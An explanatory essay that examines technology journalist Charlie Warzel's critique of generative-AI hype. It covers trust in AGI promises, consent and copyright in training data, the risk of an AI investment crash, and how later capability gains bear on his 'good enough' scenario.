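# Charlie Warzel's critique of AI hype and the generative-AI business model

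## Who Charlie Warzel is and what he argues

Charlie Warzel is an American technology journalist and a staff writer at The Atlantic, where he writes the newsletter Galaxy Brain and has hosted a weekly podcast of the same name since November 2025. Much of his recent work criticizes the companies that build generative AI, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He argues that these companies use promises about future machine intelligence to win trust, money and other people's data now, and that frightening promises can help them as much as hopeful ones.

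Generative AI is software trained on very large collections of human work to produce text, images, sound or code. Chatbots run on large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further to be useful. Developers gather much of the training material by scraping, which means copying it automatically from the internet, often without the owner's consent. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, so a company can promise it without specifying what would count as achieving it.

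"Hype" here means claims about a technology that go beyond what anyone can show at the time. A claim can therefore be hype when someone makes it and still come true later, which matters when judging Warzel's columns against later events.

### From social platforms to AI

Warzel covered digital media for the trade magazine Adweek before joining BuzzFeed, according to Roush's *The Atlantic hires Warzel to cover tech*. As a senior technology writer at BuzzFeed News, he reported on the biggest platforms, disinformation and information warfare. His work on Facebook's privacy struggles won a 2019 Mirror Award, according to his Penguin Random House author page, *Charlie Warzel*.

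The New York Times hired Warzel in 2019 as a writer at large for its Opinion section. In a memo reprinted in Talking Biz News' *BuzzFeed tech reporter Warzel to join NY Times opinion page*, the editors called the role new for Opinion and promised a regular newsletter on technology, media and politics. Warzel became the lead writer of the paper's Privacy Project and co-wrote "One Nation Tracked," a seven-part investigation of smartphone location tracking that made him a Livingston Award finalist.

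In spring 2021 he left the Times and started Galaxy Brain, a Substack newsletter. The move became public shortly after the interview in Esposito (2021), *Maybe the kind of reform that we want comes from creators being*. He joined The Atlantic that November as a contributing writer and later became a staff writer. The magazine hired him partly for his skepticism about the tech industry. Its announcement, in Editor & Publisher's *The Atlantic Announces Hire of Charlie Warzel as Staff Writer*, quotes an editor who praised his ability to "cut through the Silicon Valley hype."

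His main texts on generative AI are these:

- May 21, 2024: Warzel's *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game*, on a chatbot voice that reminded many listeners of the actor Scarlett Johansson, and on consent.
- July 2024: *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, on an AI health coach that its founders announced before they had a product.
- August 18, 2025: Warzel's *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, on living amid AI talk, and on the chance that the technology ends up merely "good enough."
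- October 2025: The Atlantic's *Here's How the AI Crash Happens*, written with his colleague Matteo Wong, on how a fall in AI stocks could spread.
- From November 2025: the podcast The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain*, with AI as one recurring subject.

The podcast is mostly conversation, with guests who often know more about the subject than the host does. By late April 2026 it had 25 numbered episodes, many of them about subjects other than AI, such as sports betting or the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. The AI episodes tend to cover effects people can already observe. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times discussed users who became delusional during long chatbot conversations, and two management trainers described how companies are and aren't adopting AI tools.

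Warzel's earlier beats show in his AI columns. In a 2021 interview with Nieman Reports, while still at the Times, he described attention as a "skeleton key," and he still reads technology news on the premise that a claim that gets everyone's attention has already benefited the person who made it. He was blunter in May 2026, when the journalist Peter Kafka asked him about meme stocks, shares whose price depends more on online enthusiasm than on earnings. In the transcript, StationLM's *The Internet's Let-It-Rip Era, With The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel* (2026), he says of anyone who builds a story that "the narrative can either become reality or it can be stronger than reality." He traced this idea to Donald Trump's behavior and gave the example of Allbirds, a shoe company whose stock rose on a plan to pivot to data centers. He mentioned the irrationality of AI investment in the same answer,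 but only in passing. Kafka replied that the Allbirds plan had a little logic to it, since people do convert old buildings into data centers.

The press release for the AI health coach reminded Warzel of "blockchain-style hype," by which he meant a list of buzzwords and big names. In the same column, he worried that insurers and data brokers would want people's health chats, a concern similar to the one behind the location-tracking series.

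Warzel did take the technology seriously early on. In March 2023 he was the guest on a podcast episode titled *The AI Revolution Could Be Bigger and Weirder Than We Can Imagine* (Thompson, 2023). The published excerpt ends with the suggestion that ordinary users should let a chatbot do some of the thinking and connecting for them instead of treating it as a machine for fetching answers, with the caveat that its inferences may be wrong.

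### The argument in four claims

Warzel's critique is spread over columns that each start from some event in the news. Four claims carry most of it.

1. Promises about the future stop people from judging present products.
2. Companies use the supposed stakes to excuse taking people's work, and deploying tools, without consent.
3. The promises support spending that puts the wider economy at risk.
4. Utopian and doom-laden predictions can both advertise the product.

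The claim about judgment comes first because the others depend on it. If people assume the next model will fix every fault in a chatbot, then no fault counts as evidence against the project, and only its promise is left to assess. Warzel sums up this attitude as "Judge us not by what you see, but by what we imagine." He grants, in a parenthesis, that many of the models have improved. This is a bigger concession than its placement suggests, because an investor or user who had bet on improvement would have been right. The concession still leaves his point about timing intact, since people have to decide today whether to hand over their medical data, and a better model two years from now won't help with that decision.

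Warzel's argument about consent starts with how AI companies evade questions about where their training data came from. He infers that the companies think a world-changing superintelligence is too important for concerns like copyright, and he presents this as an inference. He extends the argument from the data to the product, since people who never asked for AI are also told to prepare for it.

Warzel wrote in August 2025 that even people who reject the hype live in an economy that has reoriented around AI. He and Wong later described how disappointment in AI might hurt technology stocks, then indebted hedge funds, and then pension funds and ordinary investors.

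The claim about utopia and doom is the least developed in the columns. In May 2024 Warzel described OpenAI's vision of prosperity, added in brackets that the machines might instead end life on Earth, and observed that such high stakes become another reason for the company to accelerate. Both predictions imply that the product is enormously powerful, so a warning advertises it as effectively as a boast. He takes the subject further on his podcast in 2026.

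Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. If AGI arrived next year, people whose work was used without permission to build it would still have their complaint. Investors can also lose a fortune on a technology that works, by paying too much for it too early. The last claim leaves open whether AI is dangerous, since a warning can be both good advertising and true. The claim about judgment depends most on what happens next, because each promise the companies keep makes it more reasonable to have trusted them.

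Two positions that readers might expect from Warzel are missing. He does not call the technology useless. In the August 2025 column he describes it as something he finds useful in certain contexts, says that chatbots are by most accounts truly helpful for coding, and mentions summaries of long documents and study guides for students. Even on "slop," the low-effort AI-made material that fills websites and social feeds, he draws a line. He told Kafka that he hardly cares if an executive runs a LinkedIn post through ChatGPT. What he minds is the site that churns out fake lists of the ten best smoke detectors and buries the people who tested some. (Kafka objected that junk had clogged search results long before AI, and that AI has mostly sped it up.)

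He also does not call the industry's leaders liars. He opens *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith* by explaining that they are making things up about the future in the sense that nobody can know it, and that they may well believe what they say. He was harsher two months earlier, when he accused AI companies of "prevaricating" about the source of their training data, which they do know.

### What his evidence can show

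Warzel is a columnist who works mainly from interviews, close reading of what executives and employees say in public, and observation of how people behave online.

The interview behind the July 2024 column is a good example of the first method. Warzel spoke with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the entrepreneur Arianna Huffington about their new company, Thrive AI Health. Neither could tell him what the product would look like, or even whether it would be a chatbot, a smartwatch app or a voice assistant. Their answers are solid evidence about the state of the product at the time, which would be hard to get any other way, but much weaker evidence about the industry. Warzel says he normally avoids vaporware, meaning products that exist only as announcements, so he had picked a product with unusually little to show. ChatGPT, which millions of people were already using, would have been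 a harder test of the same argument. An interview is also a poor way to judge motives. When Warzel asked why people should trust the pair, Huffington talked about personalization and Altman about how much people want to be healthier. Warzel judged both answers earnest and didn't press them further, though neither really answers the question.

Another weakness of close reading is that a text usually permits more than one reading. Warzel sometimes offers more than one himself. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that the 2030s might in some ways not be wildly different from the present, Warzel suggested that Altman was either selling a friendlier future to nervous readers or hedging because progress might slow. The blog post isn't enough to determine which is right. At other times Warzel commits to a reading too quickly. In the May 2024 column he quotes Jeff Wu, an OpenAI engineer, who called it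 "deeply unfair" that a small group could build AI and take everyone's jobs. Warzel reduces Wu's answer to advice to get on board, but Wu had also suggested raising awareness and getting governments to care, which is roughly what a critic of OpenAI would recommend.

The same column shows the risk of basing an argument on an allegation. Johansson said that OpenAI had released a voice called Sky that sounded very like hers after she declined to license her own. Within days, The Washington Post reported on documents, recordings and interviews about the voice's origins. According to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Didn't Copy Scarlett Johansson's Voice for ChatGPT, Records Show*, OpenAI had hired another actress to create Sky months before Altman contacted Johansson. Warzel had worded his account carefully, writing "allegedly" and "if true" and reporting Altman's denial, which the Post's findings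 support. But he had used the episode to represent the whole industry, and the Post's reporting undercut the most striking part of the story. His complaint about scraping does not depend on Sky, and for that he could point to lawsuits from artists and publishers.

Warzel's observations of online life are vivid but hard to generalize from. His August 2025 column begins with the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta interviewing an AI recreation of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the Parkland school shooting, while viewers in the live chat struggle to say what they feel. It later describes a Reddit forum for people with chatbot partners, a joke from a man selling produce and a remark overheard at an airport. These scenes show that such things happen and convey a mood that statistics would miss, but they can't show how common such things are, as Warzel acknowledges about the Reddit forum. He also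 cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The poll supports his account of widespread unease but doesn't show whether hype caused it. People might also be uneasy because of what AI tools have already done at their workplace or in their children's school.

Warzel writes for The Atlantic, which has a stake in the subject. News organizations want AI companies to pay for their articles, so a journalist who writes about scraping belongs to one of the injured parties. The Atlantic also has a deal with OpenAI, which its own technology editor, Damon Beres, called a "devil's bargain," according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. These two interests conflict, and neither makes Warzel wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the parts of his case that a reader can check independently, such as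 the lawsuits and the spending figures, than to his sense of what the companies must be thinking.

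## Promises of AGI as a reason for trust and for taking without consent

Warzel's July 2024 column about trust is a better place to start than his May 2024 column about consent. In the July column, he explains how a company can get credit now for a machine it hasn't built, which he takes for granted in the May column.

### The argument from faith

In *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, Warzel asks how anyone can talk about a technology whose biggest effects always lie just ahead. His first premise is that AI researchers have aimed since the 1950s to build a machine that reasons at least as well as a person. Nobody had built one, so people judged each new product partly on what it did and partly on what it suggested about the next. His second premise is that when chatbots made up facts, or image generators gave people too many teeth, the companies called these problems kinks that better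 models would iron out.

Warzel concludes that the industry "effortlessly and constantly moves the goal posts," so that no present fault counts against it. This doesn't quite follow, because "the next model will fix it" is a prediction that fails if the next model has the same fault. Evidence can never refute the claim only if the company can repeat it after every release, which requires that the promise have no date. Warzel never states this condition, though his main example meets it.

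Warzel also discusses the slogan that models "just want to learn," which people credit to the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. He fairly explains it as the belief that more money, computing power and data will keep making models more capable, but he is a little quick to treat that belief as a creed. Researchers tested it every time they trained a larger model, and it could have failed.

### Thrive AI Health

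Warzel's example is Thrive AI Health, a company that Sam Altman and Arianna Huffington announced in Time magazine in July 2024 without giving a launch date. The company planned to build a health coach that would learn from a user's sleep, meals, lab results and medical data, and nudge the user toward better habits, such as swapping the third soda of the afternoon for water with lemon. In *AI-Driven Behavior Change Could Transform Health Care*, Altman and Huffington wrote of a chance to "finally reverse the trend lines on chronic diseases," and compared AI's future place in health care to the infrastructure of the New Deal.

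Time had its own interest here because it had announced a content deal with OpenAI on June 27, less than two weeks before the op-ed (Time, 2024). The magazine disclosed the deal beneath the op-ed. Another critic, Sadowski (2024), called the piece an advertorial in *Why an ‘AI health coach’ won’t solve the world’s chronic disease problems*.

Two of Warzel's complaints look weaker next to the op-ed. He wrote that the founders couldn't tell him whether the product would be an app, but they had written in the op-ed that it would be "available as a mobile app" and also inside Thrive Global's products for employers. Sadowski quoted the app line within days. The founders may well have been vaguer in conversation, where Huffington told Warzel that the coach would be available "through every possible mode." Warzel also wrote that they had compared their company to the New Deal, though strictly they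 had compared AI in general to it. That difference matters little in an op-ed announcing a company, and when Warzel asked about the comparison, Huffington didn't correct him but answered that the health-care system is broken.

Their replies on privacy are more revealing, because they address whether people will hand over their health data, while Warzel was worried about whether they should. He said he found it hard to imagine people confiding in a program that might store what they said forever. Altman replied that he had been "positively surprised" by how much people share with chatbots. Huffington made the same point to Fortune, saying that people who get value are "willing to share a lot" (Mikhail, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Thrive Global’s Arianna Huffington*).

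Warzel then asked them to consider a case in which the coach runs inside an office program such as Slack, and an employer stores the conversations badly or uses them against its staff. Altman, who had already promised to make clear what the company would store and what it would train on, replied that society might one day create an "AI privilege" like the one that protects what patients tell doctors. But legislators or courts would have to create that privilege, not OpenAI, and until they did, users would be relying on a protection that didn't exist.

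The pair had a better answer on hallucination. They said the models had improved, and that a coach limited to habits and built on peer-reviewed research would have less room to go wrong. This is a reasonable design, and bad advice about soda does little harm. But limiting the coach to habits fits poorly with the rest of the pitch. Altman told Warzel he had joined partly because he kept hearing from people who had used ChatGPT to work out a diagnosis, and the op-ed's example was a busy diabetic who needs reminders to take medication.

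The company's later history mostly bears out Warzel's suspicion. Later in 2024, TechCrunch reporters found a demo that Thrive seemed to have put online by accident. TechRadar's *The AI health coach from OpenAI and Arianna Huffington* compared it to a limited version of ChatGPT that reads data from fitness trackers, and noted a misspelled prompt and a website containing only a beta sign-up sheet. Futurism called the product "useless." The drug company Eli Lilly nevertheless invested in Thrive AI Health, according to Mikhail and Ajemian (2025) in *Arianna Huffington’s Thrive Global inks novel partnership with pharma giant Eli Lilly*.

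Huffington has kept describing the coach as a work in progress. In Masters of Scale's *Arianna Huffington thinks AI could be a GPS for the soul*, she answered a question about safety guardrails by saying that "we're just at the beginning of this journey." At a 2026 business event, she spoke of "the AI coach we are training," according to the transcript in Valence's *AI Coaching & Human Flourishing*. She also told a story there about a user who ate fried chicken every night until the coach suggested frying it in olive oil, so someone had apparently tried the coach by then.

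Meanwhile, OpenAI built its own health product. It presented the product in January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and in July it announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that American users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. The launch came a day after a lawsuit that sought to block it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). Warzel was right to doubt Thrive, but the broader idea became a real product within two years of his column.

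Warzel made no such prediction. He wrote that Thrive might turn out to be an empty shell, a data breach waiting to happen, a minor phone widget or AI's truly great app. Almost no later outcome could have contradicted that list, which is awkward in a column about claims that are hard to evaluate.

### Promises that someone can check

People have to judge any unfinished technology partly on where it is heading, as patients do when they put their hopes in a drug still in trials. Those patients are protected because researchers say in advance what result would count as success, then publish what they found. Altman and Huffington named no measure and no year for their promises about chronic disease, so nobody will ever be able to show that they fell short.

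The prediction that models would improve was loose about timing, but anyone could check it against each new release, and a good deal of it came true. Image generators, for example, learned to draw hands. Someone who trusted that prediction in 2024 was extrapolating from several years of results, so "faith" seems like the wrong word. Warzel's argument is much stronger against promises of AGI from companies that won't say what would count as AGI or when it will arrive.

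Better models make technical promises more believable, but they are very little evidence that a company will keep its promises of good conduct. Warzel could have used this distinction and mostly didn't. Thrive's press release offered "robust privacy and security guardrails," and Altman said users would understand what happened to their data. Whether a company keeps such promises depends on its management, its incentives and the law. A user could be right to expect a brilliant health coach in 2026 and still have no reason to trust the people who hold the records. This seems to be what bothers Warzel most when he asks the pair why people should trust them, and progress in AI since then hasn't resolved it.

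### The Sky voice

The May 2024 column is about conduct from the start. By Scarlett Johansson's account, Altman asked her in September 2023 to lend her voice to ChatGPT, and she declined. He tried again two days before OpenAI demonstrated a new voice assistant in May 2024. On the day of the demonstration he posted the word "her," the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI that a man falls in love with. Altman replied that OpenAI had cast the actor behind the Sky voice "before any outreach" to Johansson and had never intended the voice to resemble hers (Fortune, 2024). The company withdrew the voice anyway.

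Warzel gets one detail of the chronology wrong. ChatGPT had offered Sky as one of five voices since September 2023, and in May 2024 OpenAI showed a new, livelier assistant that used it. Warzel wrote that OpenAI "debuted Sky two days later," after its second approach to Scarlett Johansson. The error matters because it makes the voice look like a response to her silence.

The Washington Post's findings rule out that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice, but not that someone at the company wanted a voice like hers. An opinion piece in the same newspaper, *What Scarlett Johansson vs. ChatGPT says about AI*, accepted the findings and still called the idea of a coincidence "more fantastical than the robot apocalypse." Imitating a voice can be unlawful in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) that an advertiser could be liable for deliberately having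 a singer imitate Bette Midler. Deliberate imitation is harder to show in Johansson's case because of the early casting, but Altman's post makes it hard to believe that he hadn't noticed the likeness.

The episode is an odd example for an argument about consent, because OpenAI asked Johansson twice, whereas it hadn't asked the writers and artists whose work it scraped. If the company treated a film star with lawyers differently from everyone else, that is a serious complaint, but it suggests legal risk as the motive at least as much as grand ideas about the future.

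### From high stakes to ignored consent

Warzel attributes AI companies' taking of work without consent to their grand ideas, since copyright looks petty next to AGI. In his summary, a company that intends to rewrite society's rules won't feel bound by the current ones.

He had some evidence for this in 2024. Altman had told Ross Andersen, another Atlantic writer, that people in liberal democracies would do better to "cheer on the success of OpenAI" than that of authoritarian governments. But Altman was arguing for speed, and Warzel had to make the link to training data himself. OpenAI's stated defense didn't depend on that link. When a group of novelists sued, the company answered that its practices were legal as fair use, Literary Hub reported. Fair use is the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and a company with no interest in superintelligence could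 invoke it too.

OpenAI later made a similar argument explicitly in its lobbying. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, it argued that America would lose the AI race to China if American developers lost fair-use access to training data while Chinese developers kept theirs. Warzel had inferred the argument from evasive answers, though in his version the justification was superintelligence rather than competition with China.

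Warzel's other evidence is a video in which OpenAI employees took questions from a Dutch effective altruism group. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many worry about AI. Besides Jeff Wu, Warzel quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that AGI would create "tremendous wealth" and make everyone very rich if people shared that wealth at all evenly. Warzel presents this as OpenAI's justification and objects that nothing suggests the wealth will be evenly spread.

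Kokotajlo was a poor spokesman for OpenAI, however. He had resigned in April 2024, a month before the column appeared, because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, at the risk of losing his equity. In June he joined other current and former AI company employees in an open letter demanding protection for staff who warn the public. The quotation is still accurate, and remarks like his and Wu's are decent evidence of how people inside OpenAI talked in 2023, but they are weak evidence of why its managers acted as they did on copyright, which neither man was discussing.

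### Licensing deals, including The Atlantic's

By May 2024 OpenAI was also paying some publishers. Warzel mentions its agreements with Reddit, Axel Springer and Dotdash Meredith, and reports that an unnamed tech executive compared such deals to a hostage situation. The executive reasoned that AI companies would find ways to scrape the sites anyway, so publishers might as well take a small fee while they could. On this view, a signed contract doesn't show that the publisher was free to refuse.

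Eight days after the column, The Atlantic also signed a deal with OpenAI. In *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), OpenAI promised to make the magazine's articles discoverable in ChatGPT. The multi-year agreement also lets OpenAI train models on the archive and use current articles to answer questions, with citations and links, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024).

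The magazine's staff had no say in the agreement, which The Atlantic Union (2024) called "opaque." The union complained that its members had largely learned of it from outside sources. A publisher usually owns the rights to what its employees write and can license it, so a deal like this one meets the legal objection to scraping but changes little for the writers. Harper's, a rival magazine, was harsher. It put The Atlantic's logo on its cover with those of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, and explained that The Atlantic was now in effect "a tool of OpenAI" (Harper's Magazine, 2024).

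The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, defended the deal by arguing that such agreements set a market and make it "more likely that The Times wins their lawsuit" against OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2024). Courts weighing fair use must consider whether the copying harms the market for the original. If publishers already sell training rights, a company that copies without paying has arguably cost them a sale.

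Warzel's May column came out before the partnership was announced, so it had nothing to disclose. In the magazine's own article *A Devil’s Bargain With OpenAI*, Thompson told Damon Beres that the partnership would change nothing editorially, and the article noted that the editorial team doesn't report to him. At least one Atlantic article from June 2024 disclosed the partnership in a parenthesis, which the anonymous compilation *Where to get the data for training* reproduces. Warzel's July column is probably better evidence of independence, because it questioned whether OpenAI should have anything to do with people's health data less than two months after his employer partnered with the company.

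### What American courts have decided

In 2025 judges began to rule on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission, and the results only partly help Warzel.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was the most expensive training-data case for a company. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. But he refused to excuse the company for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep as a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

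Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favor. He wrote that the 13 authors had made the wrong arguments, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. He also rejected the idea that copyright would stop AI development, reasoning that if the products earn as much as the companies expect, the companies can find a way to pay. Although he ruled for Meta, his reasoning is very close to Warzel's complaint about stakes and consent.

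A third decision, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, went against the developer outright. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair-use defense from a startup that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The tool wasn't generative AI, so the ruling is only an indirect guide to chatbots. Bibas counted harm to a possible market for training data, as Thompson had hoped courts would, whereas Alsup and Chhabria declined to count lost fees from that market.

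Warzel's charge of "stealing to build the future" therefore fits the pirated libraries much better than it fits training itself. The rulings in favor of Anthropic and Meta also concerned books, while he wrote mainly about material scraped from the internet. The New York Times's suit against OpenAI is closer to his subject, and in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed its main copyright claims to proceed.

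None of these decisions contradicts his plainer claim that the companies didn't ask. Fair use is a defense for copying without permission, so a company that wins with that defense hasn't shown that anyone agreed. The Anthropic settlement doesn't show that authors consented either, because they could claim a share of the money or opt out and sue on their own only after Anthropic had copied the books.

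## AI spending, the risk of a crash and the "good enough" scenario

The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors is small next to what technology companies spend on chips and buildings. In *Here's How the AI Crash Happens* (October 2025), Warzel and Matteo Wong asked what would happen to the rest of the economy if that spending didn't pay off.

### How a crash would spread

Wong and Warzel's article in The Atlantic begins in New Carlisle, Indiana, where seven Amazon data centers for Anthropic stand on former farmland and 23 more are on the way. It cites projections that the world would spend $375 billion on AI in 2025 and half a trillion dollars in 2026. OpenAI alone intended to build at least 30 gigawatts of data centers, and Altman had said he would eventually like to add a gigawatt every week. A later paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), estimates that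 a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. At that price, 30 gigawatts would cost around $1.2 trillion, and adding a gigawatt every week would cost more than $2 trillion a year.

Revenue was far smaller than spending. Wong and Warzel cited a report that OpenAI had probably taken in $4 billion in 2024 and lost $5 billion. Microsoft lost more than $3 billion on its large stake in OpenAI in a single quarter of 2025. Nearly 80 percent of companies using AI had told the consulting firm McKinsey that it made no significant difference to their profits.

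Investors had bet on the industry anyway. Since ChatGPT came out, AI-related stocks had supplied three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500. The chipmaker Nvidia had just become the first company worth $5 trillion. Wong and Warzel call the United States an "Nvidia-state," by analogy with a petrostate, because so much depends on one company's sales. Anyone with retirement savings in an index fund is exposed to that dependence.

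The crash would start when AI companies failed to deliver what they promised. Technology stocks would fall, and hedge funds that had bought them with borrowed money would have to sell quickly to repay their lenders. Those sales would push prices down further and force more selling. The losses would then spread to pension funds, insurers, ordinary investors and non-technology stocks. In Wong and Warzel's worst case, private-equity firms would also collapse. These firms have invested in the data centers and do much of what banks do.

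Each step in this chain is possible, but the two writers don't say how likely any of them is. The part about debt has since become easier to document. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, capital expenditure at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet passed $400 billion in 2025, and analysts expect more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from these companies' operations for the first time. So they increasingly rent data centers that others have borrowed to build. Lenders can bundle those debts and sell them on, which spreads the risk but makes it hard to see who would lose money if a tenant left. An empty AI data center is poor collateral because its chips age quickly and few companies would want to rent it.

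### What "92 percent of growth" means

The article reports that AI spending accounted for 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The economist Jason Furman published the same figure that September, but for investment in information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes much besides AI. The figure doesn't show that the economy would have stood still without data centers, mainly because most of the equipment is imported.

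GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians get there by adding up spending and then taking out whatever the country bought from elsewhere:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company increases its data-center spending by $100 billion, with $75 billion going to imported chips and equipment and $25 billion to American builders and suppliers. This adds only $25 billion to GDP, because the imports are counted as investment and then subtracted. If the rest of the economy grows by $75 billion, total growth is $100 billion, and data centers directly contribute 25 percent of it. Dividing the full $100 billion of investment by total growth would wrongly put their share at 100 percent.

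*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the same 75 percent import share as this example for the actual data-center buildout. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center spending had risen above its old trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and about one percentage point of that went to imports. Furman ran these figures through the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that the buildout had made GDP about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been otherwise.

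Furman's number is compatible with the 92 percent, which is a share of growth over six months, because his compares the whole economy with a hypothetical one that had no boom. His number is the one relevant to Wong and Warzel's question of how much the country would be hurt if the spending stopped, and it seems the direct harm would not be very large.

The stock market matters more, because people spend more when their shares rise. With this effect included, Furman puts the total gain at about 0.6 percent of GDP. If both the building and the share gains reversed, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which is nowhere near a recession. He warns that this is one model and not the definitive truth. The model also treats a bust as roughly the reverse of a boom, but the danger Wong and Warzel describe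 exists only when prices fall, because an indebted fund may then have to sell its shares, while rising prices don't force anyone to buy.

Furman supports Wong and Warzel's article on one point, that AI was hiding weakness elsewhere in the economy. He finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen as a share of GDP since 2023–24. Spending on factory construction dropped 22 percent in a year.

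### Revenue caught up faster than most people expected

The $4 billion figure that made OpenAI's finances look absurd was soon out of date. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to welcome this result, but the revenue figure comes from the research group Epoch AI.

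But spending also grew, and from a much higher level. If, for illustration, $800 billion of buildings and equipment lasted five years on average, the owners would need $160 billion a year to recover their money, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. The following year's spending would add to that amount. The comparison with AI revenue is rough, because Amazon, Google and Meta also use their data centers for ordinary cloud computing and advertising. Still, $100 billion of revenue, which is not profit, isn't enough to tell whether the investment was wise.

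Nvidia's sales, however fast they grow, are even weaker evidence of whether AI spending is a bubble. They are largely the data-center owners' capital expenditure counted again as Nvidia's revenue, and they would look just as good in the last months of a bubble as in a lasting boom.

Companies that use AI would provide better evidence, but their gains are harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI developers had grown extremely fast while most firms still used AI little or not at all. Effects on jobs and productivity appeared small, though the economists did most of this work by June.

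### A dead teenager, GPT-5 and "good enough"

Warzel's August 2025 essay, *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, describes a different way for things to go wrong. It opens with Jim Acosta interviewing an AI recreation of Joaquin Oliver, a Parkland shooting victim, which Oliver's parents helped build to campaign for gun control. The chatbot answers in the language of a press release, and its voice sometimes rises to a digital shriek. The interview disgusts Warzel, but he can't bring himself to judge the parents. Oliver's mother talks to the bot for hours and loves to hear it say "I love you, Mommy" in her son's voice.

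A remark by Oliver's father connects this scene to the industry. He says the family will keep developing the bot because, as any Silicon Valley person would tell you, this is just the beginning. Warzel has heard that phrase everywhere. Using it shifts every conversation about AI to the future, where the people selling AI have the advantage, much as in his earlier argument about faith.

GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than two weeks earlier, looked to Warzel like a glimpse of the end of that future. Altman had promised Ph.D.-level expertise on any topic. Early users found made-up facts, simple arithmetic mistakes and basic reasoning failures, and some who had grown attached to older versions felt bereft at losing them. Altman was also stressing the product's design and usability. Warzel took all this as close to an admission that superintelligence was "still just a concept."

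He then asks what happens if AI turns out to be "good enough, useful to many without being revolutionary." In this scenario the models still hallucinate and never become truly inventive, but people go on using them, so there is no moment when everyone sees that the promises have failed. Meanwhile students stop thinking for themselves, junk fills the internet, and governments and investors rearrange the world around a machine that isn't coming. Warzel calls this the real doomer scenario and says it frightens him because it is the only one that doesn't sound insane.

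Warzel bases the scenario on the claims that today's models only predict and arrange pieces of language, and that there is "little compelling evidence that they will evolve" without a huge research breakthrough. Wong and Warzel rely on a similar claim in the crash article, that the improvements from one model to the next are shrinking.

### Progress after GPT-5

The premise of stalled progress proved wrong, and there was evidence against it when Warzel wrote. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, noted that GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Two days after Warzel's essay, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI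 timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically.

GPT-5 fell short of what people had hoped for, including Greenblatt, who had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then. Compared with earlier models, though, its improvement fit a trend that was accelerating. Many others shared Warzel's view that it was a turning point. That same week, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *“AI” skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) listed his headline among several suggesting that enthusiasm for AI was fading.

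The trend then steepened further. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours, up from its predecessor's five, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She didn't take the twelve-hour estimate literally, because the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. By November METR had added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that some abilities were still growing exponentially but were getting harder to measure.

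Mathematics was the bigger surprise. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations that describe flowing fluids, in September 2026. By October, according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of other open problems. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted progress like this in July 2025, Gary Marcus, another AI critic, called it "pure fantasy." Warzel's arguments differ from Marcus's, and he never made so specific a prediction.

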